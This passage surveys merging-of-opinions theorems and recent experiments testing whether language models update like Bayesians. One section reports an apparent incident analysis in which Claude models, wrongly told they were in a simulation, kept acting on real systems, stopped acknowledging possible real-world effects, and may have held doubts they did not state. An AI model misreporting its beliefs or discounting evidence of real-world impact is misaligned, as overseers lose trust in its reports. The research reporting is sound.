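Giving positive probability to every finite run of data does not guarantee absolute continuity. P and Q both do this, since either coin can produce any finite run, yet they never come any closer. Miller and Sanchirico think people find absolute continuity plausible because they carry over intuitions from finite problems. Over ten tosses, a reasoner who gives all 1,024 sequences the same probability excludes nothing, so every other measure is absolutely continuous with respect to this one. Over infinitely many tosses, the same rule describes a fair coin, and anyone who follows it is certain that the long-run share of heads is exactly one half.

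They suggest thinking of a reasoner's opinions as a tree. Each node is a finite run of tosses, and at each node the reasoner assigns a probability to heads on the next toss. These probabilities can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Conditionalisation only requires the reasoner to use the number at the node matching the tosses so far. If two people filled in their trees at random, choosing each number uniformly between 0 and 1, the gap between their forecasts would average 1/3 at every toss, no matter how many tosses they had already seen.

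People expect the future to resemble the past, so their opinions, unlike a random tree, have similar numbers at similar nodes. Miller and Sanchirico accept that absolute continuity is reasonable when everyone believes the observations are independent draws from one distribution with a finite number of unknown parameters. The sceptic and the optimist are in this position, but they already agree about how the coin works and only need to learn one number.

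Miller and Sanchirico object to the grain of truth for a similar reason. A prior can give positive weight to only countably many of the uncountably many possible measures, so to be sure of having a grain of truth, a reasoner would need to know, before seeing any data, a countable list of measures that includes the true one. They recommend that economists stop looking for mild conditions on priors that guarantee convergence and instead state explicit restrictions on beliefs, based on what is known about human behaviour.

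### A running total of the gaps

The numbers on the two trees determine whether absolute continuity holds. If two people forecast heads with probabilities p and q, the squared Hellinger gap between their forecasts is

h = (√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))².

When p and q are close, this gap is roughly (p − q)² / 4p(1 − p). If P allows every finite history that Q allows, then Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P exactly when the sum of these gaps over all tosses is finite with Q-probability one. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces results of this kind to work by Kabanov and colleagues in 1977, which generalised Kakutani's result for independent observations.

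The table applies this to some of the coin forecasters, with a coin of bias 0.65 in the last two rows.

| Forecasters | Typical squared gap at toss n | Sum over all tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of 0.5 and certain of 0.6 | 0.01 | Infinite |
| The sceptic and someone who knows the bias | 1/(4n) | Infinite |
| The sceptic and the optimist | 54/n² | Finite |

The middle row shows why the sceptic merges only weakly with the truth. The gaps shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, by about 0.6 for every tenfold increase in the number of tosses.

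Strong merging is impossible without absolute continuity. Suppose Q gives some event a positive probability and P gives it zero. If the event is going to happen, Q's probability for it almost surely rises towards 1 as the data come in, but P's stays at zero, so the distance between them approaches 1. Kalai and Lehrer proved this converse of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem in 1994, and Pomatto and colleagues proved a version without countable additivity. Both proofs require that P can conditionalise on whatever data arrive. The assumption and the conclusion are therefore equivalent, so Miller and Sanchirico's complaint is literally true of strong merging.

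Weak merging requires only that the gaps shrink to zero, so their sum can be infinite. *Compatible Measures and Merging* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for Lehrer and Smorodinsky's even looser form, agreement at almost all times. For example, two forecasters might agree perfectly except at tosses 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where their probabilities differ by 0.3. They do not merge weakly, but they agree at almost all times because the share of tosses on which they disagree goes to zero. The random trees fail this looser test too, so some similarity between the priors is still necessary.

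### Consensus or polarisation

Philosophers have asked what happens when the condition only partly holds. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, start from a standard theorem that any measure P can be split with respect to another measure Q:

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ.

Here Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, Pˢ and Q are mutually singular, and δ is between 0 and 1. Nielsen and Stewart call δ the degree of absolute continuity. They prove that if Q allows every finite run of data that P allows, then P gives probability δ to the two reasoners' opinions merging and probability 1 − δ to the distance between those opinions going to 1, which they call polarisation.

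We can think of P as a reasoner who believes that a coin with bias δ will decide whether the data come from Pᵃ or Pˢ. If they come from Pᵃ, the forecasts of P and Q both merge with those of Pᵃ, and so with each other. Some event is certain under Pˢ and impossible under Q, so if the data come from Pˢ, P's probability for that event rises towards 1 while Q's stays at zero. P therefore cannot coherently expect the distance to settle at 0.6 or to swing back and forth for ever. For example, when P has a flat prior over all biases and Q has a flat prior from 0 to 1/2, δ is one half, and the simulated distances all went to 0 or 1.

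Nielsen and Stewart conclude that guaranteed agreement is an artefact of assuming absolute continuity. But their law shows that a small violation does little harm. If P gives a probability of one in a million to an event that Q excludes, and P and Q otherwise agree, P still gives merging a probability of 0.999999. "Polarisation" can also be less serious than it sounds, because it refers to forecasts of the whole infinite future. Someone certain that a coin's bias is 0.5 and someone certain that it is 0.5001 are polarised in this sense, although few people would care about the difference.

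They also show that shared evidence can make people disagree about a claim they had agreed on. Suppose one person gives a claim G probability 0.1 and another gives it 0.9, and both are about to watch a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with G. Let A be the event that either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails. Both give A probability 1/2. If the coin lands heads, their probabilities for A become 0.1 and 0.9, and if it lands tails, they become 0.9 and 0.1. Both have reasoned correctly. The overall distance between their opinions is 0.8 before and after the toss, so the toss has extended their disagreement about G to A.

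Uncertain evidence can also prevent agreement. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem assumes that reasoners are certain of what they have observed, but someone who glimpses a card in poor light may become only 80% sure it is red. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to uncertain evidence that is "solid", which roughly means that later learning does not change the probabilities it produced. When the evidence is "fluid", opinions do not generally merge, and Huttegger concludes that rational people can be expected to keep disagreeing in many such situations.

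### Could rationality require it?

Nielsen and Stewart reject the idea that reasoners ought to satisfy absolute continuity, an idea that would make the strength of the condition less of a problem. They reject it because absolute continuity is a relation between two measures, and there is no obvious measure that everyone's prior should be compared with. When the possible outcomes form a continuum, no single measure would suit every prior. Absolute continuity is also a poor guide to whether two people's views are similar. Two people can satisfy it when one gives an event a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, but not when one gives it a millionth and the other gives it zero.

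In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher John Earman considered the suggestion that scientists' decisions about what to give probability zero help to define a scientific community. Scientists in the same community would then satisfy absolute continuity automatically. But this does not support the idea that science is objective, since the theorem would not apply to two communities that give probability zero to different things. Earman was generally sceptical of how much philosophers had made of these theorems, and called "almost surely" a "rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept". Nielsen and Stewart add that if membership of a community requires absolute continuity by definition, the claim that real scientists satisfy it can no longer be tested against evidence.

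Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, credits Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld with extending the theorem from pairs to larger groups in 1990. For a finite group the extension is simple, because if every pair merges, the largest gap in the group goes to zero. It is harder for an infinite group, because every pair can merge while some members remain far apart at every stage. For example, a group could contain one coin forecaster for every whole number m, whose prior is equivalent to having already seen one head and m tails. Any two of them will merge. But after 1,000 tosses with 650 heads, the member whose m is a million still gives heads a probability of less than 0.001, and at every later stage some other member will be as far behind.

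Schervish and Seidenfeld therefore had to restrict the range of opinions in the group. The whole group merges, for example, if everyone's opinion is a weighted average of the same finite list of opinions and the opinions on the list agree on what is possible. Updating a weighted average gives a weighted average of the updated opinions, so when the opinions on the list merge, everyone's opinions merge too.

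### Agreement about what counts as random

Zaffora Blando describes the shared assumption differently, for reasoners whose priors a computer program can calculate. Every prior implies statistical laws, properties that the data will have with probability one. For example, someone who believes a coin is fair expects half the tosses to be heads in the long run. Roughly, a sequence is random relative to a prior if it satisfies every such law that a program can specify. Without the restriction to programs, no sequence would be random relative to the fair-coin prior, because each sequence breaks the law that the data will differ from that sequence.

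Zaffora Blando shows that if every sequence random relative to Q is also random relative to P, then Q assigns probability 1 to the opinions of P and Q merging. The proof first shows that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. Suppose it were not, so that some event has probability above a positive number r under Q and zero under P. Then for each n, a program can find a finite list of finite runs whose total probability is above r under Q but below 2^(−n) under P. With Q-probability at least r, the data will match infinitely many of these lists. Any sequence that does so breaks one of P's laws and so is not random relative to P. But some of these sequences are random relative to Q, which contradicts the hypothesis that every sequence random relative to Q is random relative to P.

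The result holds for several standard definitions of randomness but fails for weak 1-randomness, which covers only laws that a finite amount of data can confirm, such as "a head will eventually appear", and doesn't require the share of heads to approach a limit. Zaffora Blando leaves open whether agreement in this sense is enough for weak merging.

This makes the assumption easier to interpret, since the reasoners must agree about which large-scale regularities the world could have, even if they disagree about the next observation. But it doesn't weaken the assumption, because agreeing about randomness is equivalent to absolute continuity under some definitions and strictly stronger under others. Miller and Sanchirico could fairly reply that people who agree on all the statistical laws have little left to learn from each other.

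### Belot's charge of arrogance

The philosopher Gordon Belot objected to the theorems' conclusion as well as their assumptions. Coherence alone requires a Bayesian to be certain of learning the truth about any question that the data will settle. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that this counts against Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because it requires a kind of arrogance.

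In one of his examples, a reasoner sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and has to decide whether the number is rational, meaning that its digits eventually repeat. The reasoner gives half their prior to fair coin tosses, which almost surely produce an irrational number, and half to repeating sequences, including a probability of one in a thousand for endless zeros. After thirty zeros, the odds are over a million to one that the number is rational. Irregular digits would then rule out endless zeros, and enough of them can make the reasoner nearly certain that the number is irrational. A repeating pattern after that can change the reasoner's mind again. If the reasoner's mind can always be changed in both directions, some sequences will keep changing it for ever.

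Such sequences are typical in Freedman's topological sense, yet the reasoner must give them a total probability of zero. However, topology is a questionable guide to how modest people should be, because anyone who gave typical sets a high probability would have to be nearly sure that a coin's share of heads never settles to a long-run value.

In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), Huttegger replies that most of the worry disappears if we consider a large but finite number of observations. After any finite number, the reasoner gives some positive probability to being badly wrong, and the theorem implies only that this probability becomes small as the number grows. The reasoner is therefore not certain of being close to the truth at any stage a real inquirer could reach. The reasoner is still very confident of eventual success, though, which a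 critic might consider immodest for a hard question.

Another way out is to give up countable additivity, as the philosopher Adam Elga suggested in 2016. Suppose a machine will print a whole number, chosen either by counting tosses of a fair coin until the first head or by a lottery in which every whole number is equally likely. Countable additivity rules out such a lottery, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one. Finite additivity alone allows it if each number has probability zero. A reasoner who gives the two methods equal probability is then not certain of learning which one the machine used. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) notes that people who use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers can also escape the argument.

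The escape has a drawback in this example, because the reasoner becomes certain that the machine tossed a coin, whatever number it prints. Any number it prints had a positive probability under the coin tosses and zero probability under the lottery. If the machine actually used the lottery, the reasoner is certain of a falsehood, and could have predicted this. Gong and colleagues call such opinions deceptive, because the reasoner cannot tell becoming certain of a truth from becoming certain of a falsehood. They raise this possibility in response to Elga.

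Pomatto and colleagues found another problem with allowing opinions that are only finitely additive. Suppose Bob claims to know the probabilities of a series of 0s and 1s, and Alice wants a test that an honest expert will usually pass. She could reject Bob if the series opens with a run of 1s to which his announced opinion gave a probability below 1%. If he announced a fair coin, seven 1s would be enough. If Bob knows nothing and picks at random from a finite list of countably additive opinions that give endless 1s a probability of zero, a long enough run of 1s will lead the test to reject every opinion on the list. But an opinion that is only finitely additive can give endless 1s a probability of zero and still give every finite run of 1s a probability above 1%, so the test may never reject it. They prove that if Bob may announce any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms, he can pass every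 test of the kind Alice wants almost as often as an honest expert, whatever the data. If his opinion must merge with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it, Alice has a test he cannot cheat.

### Betting against the forecasters

Vladimir Vovk, a computer scientist, also tests forecasters, but assumes nothing about their priors. In Vovk's game, two forecasters each announce probabilities for the next observation, and a separate gambler bets against each forecaster at the announced odds. Each gambler starts with £1 and may never go into debt. If a forecaster's probabilities are correct, the chance that the gambler ever reaches £100 is at most 1%, so a large fortune is strong evidence against the forecaster.

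Suppose one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the other always gives it 0.6. Vovk's strategy changes the gamblers' fortunes as follows.

| Result | Fortune of gambler against 0.5 | Fortune of gambler against 0.6 | Product of the two fortunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | × 1.101 | × 0.918 | × 1.0102 |
| Tails | × 0.899 | × 1.124 | × 1.0102 |

The product of the two gamblers' capital grows by about 1% a toss, however the coin lands. After 1,000 tosses it is about 25,700, so at least one gambler has turned £1 into £160 or more. If 550 of the tosses were heads, the gamblers would have about £150 and £170, which would be evidence against both forecasters.

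In general, each observation multiplies the product by 1/(1 − h/2)², where h is the squared Hellinger distance between the two forecasts. The product grows without limit exactly when the sum of the h values is infinite. The same sum determines whether absolute continuity holds, but here it measures the forecasters' disagreement on the data that occurred. Vovk also proves a converse: if the first forecaster withstands the betting, and the second never excludes an outcome that the first allows, then the second withstands it exactly when the sum is finite.

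*Convergence of opinions* (Vovk 2023) extends the game to forecasts of the whole future. The gambler waits until the two forecasts are far enough apart, finds a number of observations m over which they already differ noticeably, and buys a contract from each forecaster that pays out after m steps. Each time, the product of the two fortunes grows by at least a fixed factor. By dividing the initial stake among strategies that act on smaller and smaller differences, the gambler ensures that either the forecasts converge in total variation distance or at least one of the fortunes grows without limit.

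Vovk's theorem avoids the dispute over absolute continuity because it assumes nothing about whether the forecasters' opinions are compatible. It holds for every sequence of data, without excluding a set of probability zero, and does not require the forecasters to update by Bayes' rule. Its conclusion is also weaker, because the forecasters can disagree forever if at least one of them keeps losing money to the gamblers.

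If the agents stuck at 0.6 and 0.4 watch a fair coin land heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, Vovk's gamblers would each turn £1 into about £700 million, which is overwhelming evidence that both agents are wrong. But the theorem neither requires the agents to change their minds nor specifies what they should believe instead.

Vovk considers it a big disadvantage that the result about the whole future gives no rate, although the results for the next observation are exact at every stage. The approach also works only for disagreements that data can settle. The two analysts who disagreed about a secret weapons programme made converging forecasts of the inspectors' tests, so betting on the tests would not necessarily discredit either of them.

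## 2023–2026: Whether language models update as the theorems require

The theorems describe idealised reasoners. For many language models, researchers can read the probabilities directly, token by token, and several groups have used them to check how far the models behave like Bayesians.

### Learning from a corpus and learning from a prompt

A language model learns in two ways. During training, its parameters change. Afterwards they stay fixed, and the model responds to the text in its prompt.

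None of the merging theorems covers pretraining or post-training. In pretraining, the corpus is the data stream, and the closest thing to a prior is the set of probabilities the model assigns with its random starting parameters. The updating rule is gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each batch of text to make that text slightly more probable. A Bayesian who has already taken a page into account learns nothing by rereading it and reaches the same posterior whatever order the pages come in, whereas repetition and order both affect the result of gradient descent. Post-training is even further from Bayes' rule. Developers reward the model for responses that people or automatic graders prefer, so a response becomes more probable because it scored well, whether or not it is evidence of anything.

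When a language model's parameters are fixed, the trained model supplies the prior and the prompt supplies the data. The model's probability for a text is the product of its successive forecasts, so its forecast after a prompt equals its probability for the prompt followed by the next token, divided by its probability for the prompt. This is conditionalisation, which means that a model with fixed parameters always follows Bayes' rule when it forecasts tokens. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies to two such models reading the same text, provided one is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

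This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people usually care about what a text describes, not its next token. A model that reads a list of coin tosses need not forecast as if the coin had a fixed bias, and the probability it states for a claim need not match the one its forecasts imply. Most experiments test for these further properties.

### A small gap on every token

Language models normally give every finite text a positive probability, but this does not guarantee absolute continuity. The person certain that a coin's bias is 0.30 and the person certain that it is 0.75 also give every finite sequence of tosses a positive probability, yet neither's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to the other's.

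Suppose model Q generates a text and model P forecasts it, with an average log loss 0.01 nats per token higher than Q's own. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) Forecasting a fair coin as if it landed heads 57% of the time adds about the same loss per toss. For any event concerning the next token, the two models' probabilities differ on average by at most 0.07. But after 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, the expected log-likelihood ratio is 10, which corresponds to Q giving the text about 22,000 times the probability that P gives it. After 10,000 tokens it is 100, and if the gap persists it grows without limit. Under absolute continuity, the ratio would almost surely settle at a finite value when Q generates the text, and the gaps between forecasts would have a finite total.

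The 0.01 is an average over texts, so the gap could vanish after a few pages in half of them and stay at 0.02 in the rest. Q would then give merging a probability of one half. For Q to be certain of merging, the gap has to shrink with further reading in nearly every text, and faster than the 1/n rate at which the sceptic's gaps from the true coin added up to infinity.

### Coins in the prompt

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests whether in-context learning, which is learning from examples in the prompt, has a property that Bayesian updating requires when the order of the data does not matter. A Bayesian who thinks a coin has a fixed bias gives the next toss and the tenth toss from now the same probability of heads. If the Bayesian simulates the nine tosses before the tenth, drawing each from their own forecasts, the forecast for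 the tenth will vary between simulations, but its average will equal the forecast for the next toss. Forecasts with this property form a martingale. A model fails the test if its forecasts shift, on average, when it conditions on data it generated itself.

Falck and colleagues showed models 50 tosses of a coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and let each model continue the sequence many times. They compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian with a uniform prior. Over continuations of 25 tosses, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of GPT-3 mostly stayed inside the range, while GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Failures were more common over 100 tosses. Small lapses are more likely to show up in longer runs. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the pattern at each step, 63% of 100-step runs will contain a departure. With numbers drawn from a bell curve,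 every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. With short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Strictly, their results are evidence only against Bayesian updating that treats the order of the data as irrelevant. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin's bias was changing, or that a person had made up the sequence, could fail the same test. A model trained on many invented coin tosses might be right to allow for the second possibility.

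Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. To measure the models' priors, they first gave them 50 variants of sentences like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and recorded the probabilities of heads and tails. Every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, models without instruction tuning (post-training to follow instructions) largely ignored it and gave heads a probability of about 0.6 to 0.8. Example tosses in the prompt worked better. As few as three moved Llama 3.1 8B noticeably towards the right forecast, although 100 did not take it all the way. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updating. If they are right, that makes merging more likely, because the theorems allow any prior that doesn't rule out anything important.

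Newer tests found more problems with the updating itself. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, 100 tosses, one per turn of a conversation. The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to one half, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. In a test using real disputes posted on Reddit, models that talked with a simulated poster leaned more towards the poster than models that only observed the same evidence.

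### Forgetting

Gupta and colleagues also measured how quickly models discount old evidence. In runs of 100 tosses, they changed the bias from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They then fitted a Bayesian updater to each model's forecasts, one that multiplies all earlier counts by a factor γ before adding each new toss. With γ = 1, this is ordinary updating. With γ below 1, the total weight of past tosses never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is the model's effective memory in tosses.

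| Model | γ without instruction tuning | Tosses remembered | γ with instruction tuning | Tosses remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

A γ below 1 need not be a mistake, since someone who believes that coins can change should discount old tosses, but it prevents merging. If the two versions of Llama kept these values of γ over an endless run of fair tosses, their forecasts would go on differing by about 0.23, because each forecast would always depend on its own short stretch of recent results.

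*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to isolate the effect of forgetting on a whole group. In it, 20 agents debate whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. Each agent's opinion is a pair of counts, for and against, like the sceptic's imaginary heads and tails, and is stored outside the language model. One call to the model turns the opinion into a comment. Another scores the comment between 0 and 1, and each listener adds the score to its counts. An agent whose counts start with a large total, κ, is stubborn.

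If nobody forgets, an agent's starting opinion has weight κ/(κ + t) after t comments. This falls to zero however stubborn the agent is, so all the agents end up relying on the same comments and therefore agree. If the counts from comments fade by a factor γ at each step while the starting counts do not, the weight of the starting opinion settles at

κ(1 − γ) / [κ(1 − γ) + 1].

With γ = 0.7, this is 0.83 for a stubborn agent with κ = 16 and 0.23 for a pliable one with κ = 1. Disagreement then lasts forever. In a group of GPT-5.4 mini agents with stubborn agents at both extremes, the standard deviation of final opinions was about 0.23 with forgetting and 0.01 without.

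Groups made up entirely of very pliable agents agreed either way, but not always on their average starting opinion of 0.50. Groups run on GPT-5.4 settled there, but those run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled at 0.15 and those on Llama 4 Scout at 0.01, because opinions shifted in one direction each time the models wrote and read comments.

Akbar and colleagues call the version without forgetting "exact Bayes", but it is exact only for an agent who treats every comment as new, independent evidence. Most comments aren't, because the 20 agents repeat themselves for 20 rounds. A more careful Bayesian would ask what each speaker had learned since last speaking, as Alice and Bob did with the lockers. The lasting disagreement also follows from a rule the researchers wrote, so the simulation shows what forgetting would do but not how much language models forget.

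Yet a language model with a limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, resembles Akbar and colleagues' forgetful agents. Its parameters, which carry the prior, stay fixed while the oldest evidence drops out of the window. If the sceptic and the optimist could each use only the last 100 tosses, the gap between their forecasts would shrink to 7/109, or about 0.064, and stay there.

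For any two models with fixed parameters and fixed context windows, the gap between their forecasts depends only on the text now in the window. There are finitely many possible windows, so in an endless text at least one must recur infinitely often. Unless the models agree exactly on every window that does, the gaps add up to infinity and absolute continuity fails. Such a recurrence could take far longer than the age of the universe, but the practical effect appears as soon as the window is full, when new evidence starts to replace old evidence instead of adding to it. Models that keep notes or summarise earlier text can use evidence from further back, but a summary also discards evidence, and two models may keep different parts.

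### Models that reason before they answer

The coin experiments mostly measured forecasts that models made immediately, but many newer models first write out a chain of reasoning. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this reasoning makes their beliefs more Bayesian. A Bayesian's probability for a claim is a martingale, so its current value should not predict the direction of the next change. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum and decisions on academic papers. A separate model estimated the belief expressed at each step, and the researchers measured how well the starting belief predicted the change.

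In 51 of 54 set-ups using a chain of reasoning, the models' beliefs moved further in the direction they already leaned. The average score for this tendency was 0.04 per step for forecasting and 0.10 for contested opinions. A score of 0.10 means a belief of 0.8 gains 0.04 relative to a belief of 0.4 at each step. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped.

A positive score does not by itself prove bad reasoning. A Bayesian whose first answers were too cautious would also tend to become more confident in the direction of those answers, because the evidence would support them. However, that Bayesian's later beliefs should be more accurate, and on the forecasting questions He and colleagues found that set-ups with more entrenchment had worse forecasts. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were already worse than always answering 0.5.

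Reasoning helps greatly when the problem is fully specified. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented a world of eight protein classes and six experiments, with made-up names so that models could not rely on memory. The prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed to compute the posterior. Without reasoning, five open models soon departed widely from the correct posterior, and their final probability for the true protein was more than 0.3 below that of a Bayesian choosing its own experiments. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior after every experiment, and their remaining errors were slips in arithmetic.

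In a harder version with no formula for the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method it needed but could not run one, and its answers were poor. When given a tool for running code, it wrote a suitable simulation, and its answers matched the Bayesian's.

Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books, sets of bets at a model's own stated odds that lose money whatever happens. When they put related questions to a model in separate chats, usually more than half of the sets of answers allowed one. In a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. So the answers in one conversation may come from something close to a single probability measure, but the answers across conversations do not. Because two copies of one model can disagree, it is unclear what to count as each system's opinion when asking whether two AI systems agree.

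### Weighing real evidence

Scientific evidence does not come with stated probabilities. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built 96,000 cases from published biology. Each case states a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in one type of cancer cell, and then reveals up to 16 related findings. The model gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses are true.

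Shown one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would give the true one the higher probability about three times in four. But by squared error, their probabilities were not significantly better than answering 0.5 every time. All the models also overreacted to new findings. Igoe and colleagues measured this with a slope that equals 1 if updates are the right size and is lower if they are too large. The slope was 0.13 for Qwen3, an open model, when it answered without reasoning. At that slope, a finding that led the model to multiply its odds by 10 justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. The two frontier models had higher slopes, but they were still below 1.

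Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 with a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when a forecaster states the correct probability. The slope rose to 0.89, close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance. He and colleagues cite work by Linlu Qiu and others that trains models to copy an ideal Bayesian's predictions, but think such methods tend to need extra machinery that limits their use.

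Reasoners who update by the wrong amount can still agree in the long run. A reasoner who counts every coin toss eight times forecasts heads with probability (8k + 1)/(8n + 2) after k heads in n tosses, which still approaches the coin's bias. Sensitivity to the order or grouping of evidence is worse, because two models could see the same facts in different orders and reach different conclusions. When the untrained Qwen3 saw a supporting and an opposing finding together, the effect on its odds differed from the combined effect of seeing each separately by a factor of about 5.7. Training reduced this factor to less than 1.3. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that estimate the probability of a conviction from successive pieces of evidence. Their estimates fell sharply when weak evidence came after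 strong evidence.

### A belief that outlasted the evidence

Laboratory tests might miss failures that develop over a long task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses several cases in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

Over many hours, Claude Mythos 5 received a long series of outputs from real systems. Anthropic showed these outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged that 79% came from a real system. In its reasoning during the task, the model clearly identified about 1% as signs of reality, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest. At one point it called what it had found "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". An internal research model of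 similar ability investigated the question at length. It found genuine security certificates and some replies that seemed implausibly fast, and decided that it was in a complete replica of the internet. Separate copies judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to reality, while the model itself judged 31% that way in its reasoning.

Bayes' rule would produce some of the difference. The copies had not read the instruction that everything was simulated, so they began with a different prior. A perfect replica would also produce the same outputs as the real internet, so those outputs can't help a reasoner tell the two apart. But it is unlikely that anyone built a perfect replica, and if the simulation is even slightly imperfect, evidence adds up quickly. If the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, seven independent signs that are each twice as probable on the real internet make the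 real internet the more likely explanation.

Other findings are harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating. Anthropic paused the record of Mythos 5's task at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model admitted this possibility in about 88% of answers early in the task and almost none later, though the evidence that the systems were real had grown. The share rose to about 40% after a compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary so that the work fits in the context window. Describing the question as private also raised the share, from 13% to 27%. Neither the summary of old evidence nor the promise of privacy gave the model new evidence about whether the internet was real.

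Using tools that read the model's internal state, Anthropic found weak evidence that it had doubts it did not express. If so, the beliefs it stated differed somewhat from those it held, which would affect any method that relies on two AI systems reporting their probabilities to each other. Anthropic used other models to classify most of this material and warns that the absolute percentages are less reliable than the comparisons.

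### More capable successors

Many of these failures have shrunk as models improved or received better training. Reasoning made protein inference nearly exact, code made the harder version feasible, and a scoring rule corrected the size of Qwen3's updates. Anthropic found the lowest rates of biased reasoning in its newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. So a 2024 model's failure on a test is weak evidence about 2026 models and even weaker evidence about later ones.

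Success in these tests also only partly carries over to other settings. Filbry and colleagues gave their models the prior and the meaning of every observation, but two reasoners may disagree about both. Acemoglu and colleagues' two analysts updated without error, yet their final probabilities that there was a weapons programme were at least a third apart. Training on outcomes needs many questions with known answers, and what a model learns from it may not transfer to new subjects. Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third. Its probabilities stayed well calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

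No experiment of this kind can establish absolute continuity between two models, because absolute continuity is a condition on infinitely long texts and every test is finite. Two models could have a persistent gap of one ten-millionth of a nat per token, which would add only 0.1 to the expected log-likelihood ratio over a million-token test. An experiment can measure whether, and how fast, the gap between two models' forecasts shrinks as they read more of the same text.

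## 2024–2026: Whether models trained on different corpora agree

If two language models make nearly the same forecasts after training on different corpora, then reading the same text afterwards can bring them only slightly closer. Researchers have rarely measured directly how much models' forecasts differ. Most of the evidence is about how models represent their inputs and which answers they give to test questions.

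### Similar internal maps

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called the input's representation. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a single statistical model of the world, whether they learn from pictures or from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

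Huh and colleagues support the idea with an idealised case. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and each kind of event always produces the same picture and the same caption, which nothing else produces. Some networks learn by working out which observations tend to occur close together in time. Once fully trained, such a network gives observations a and b a similarity of

log [P(a and b occur close together) / (P(a) × P(b))],

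plus a constant. If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 4 plus the constant, whether the network has seen the pictures or the captions. The two networks therefore end up with the same map. They agree because both have learned the truth about which events go together. Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, and Huh and colleagues accept that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

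Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten nearest pictures on a vision model's map and the ten nearest captions on a language model's map, and calculated what share of the ten matched. Unrelated maps score about 0.01 on average, and identical maps score 1. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. They left open whether that was a strong result.

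Later work found that part of the trend came from the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons larger models can score as more alike when they aren't. Many measures give unrelated maps a positive score, which rises with the length of the lists of numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings between pictures and captions, repeated the whole procedure, and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of the maps' overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure.

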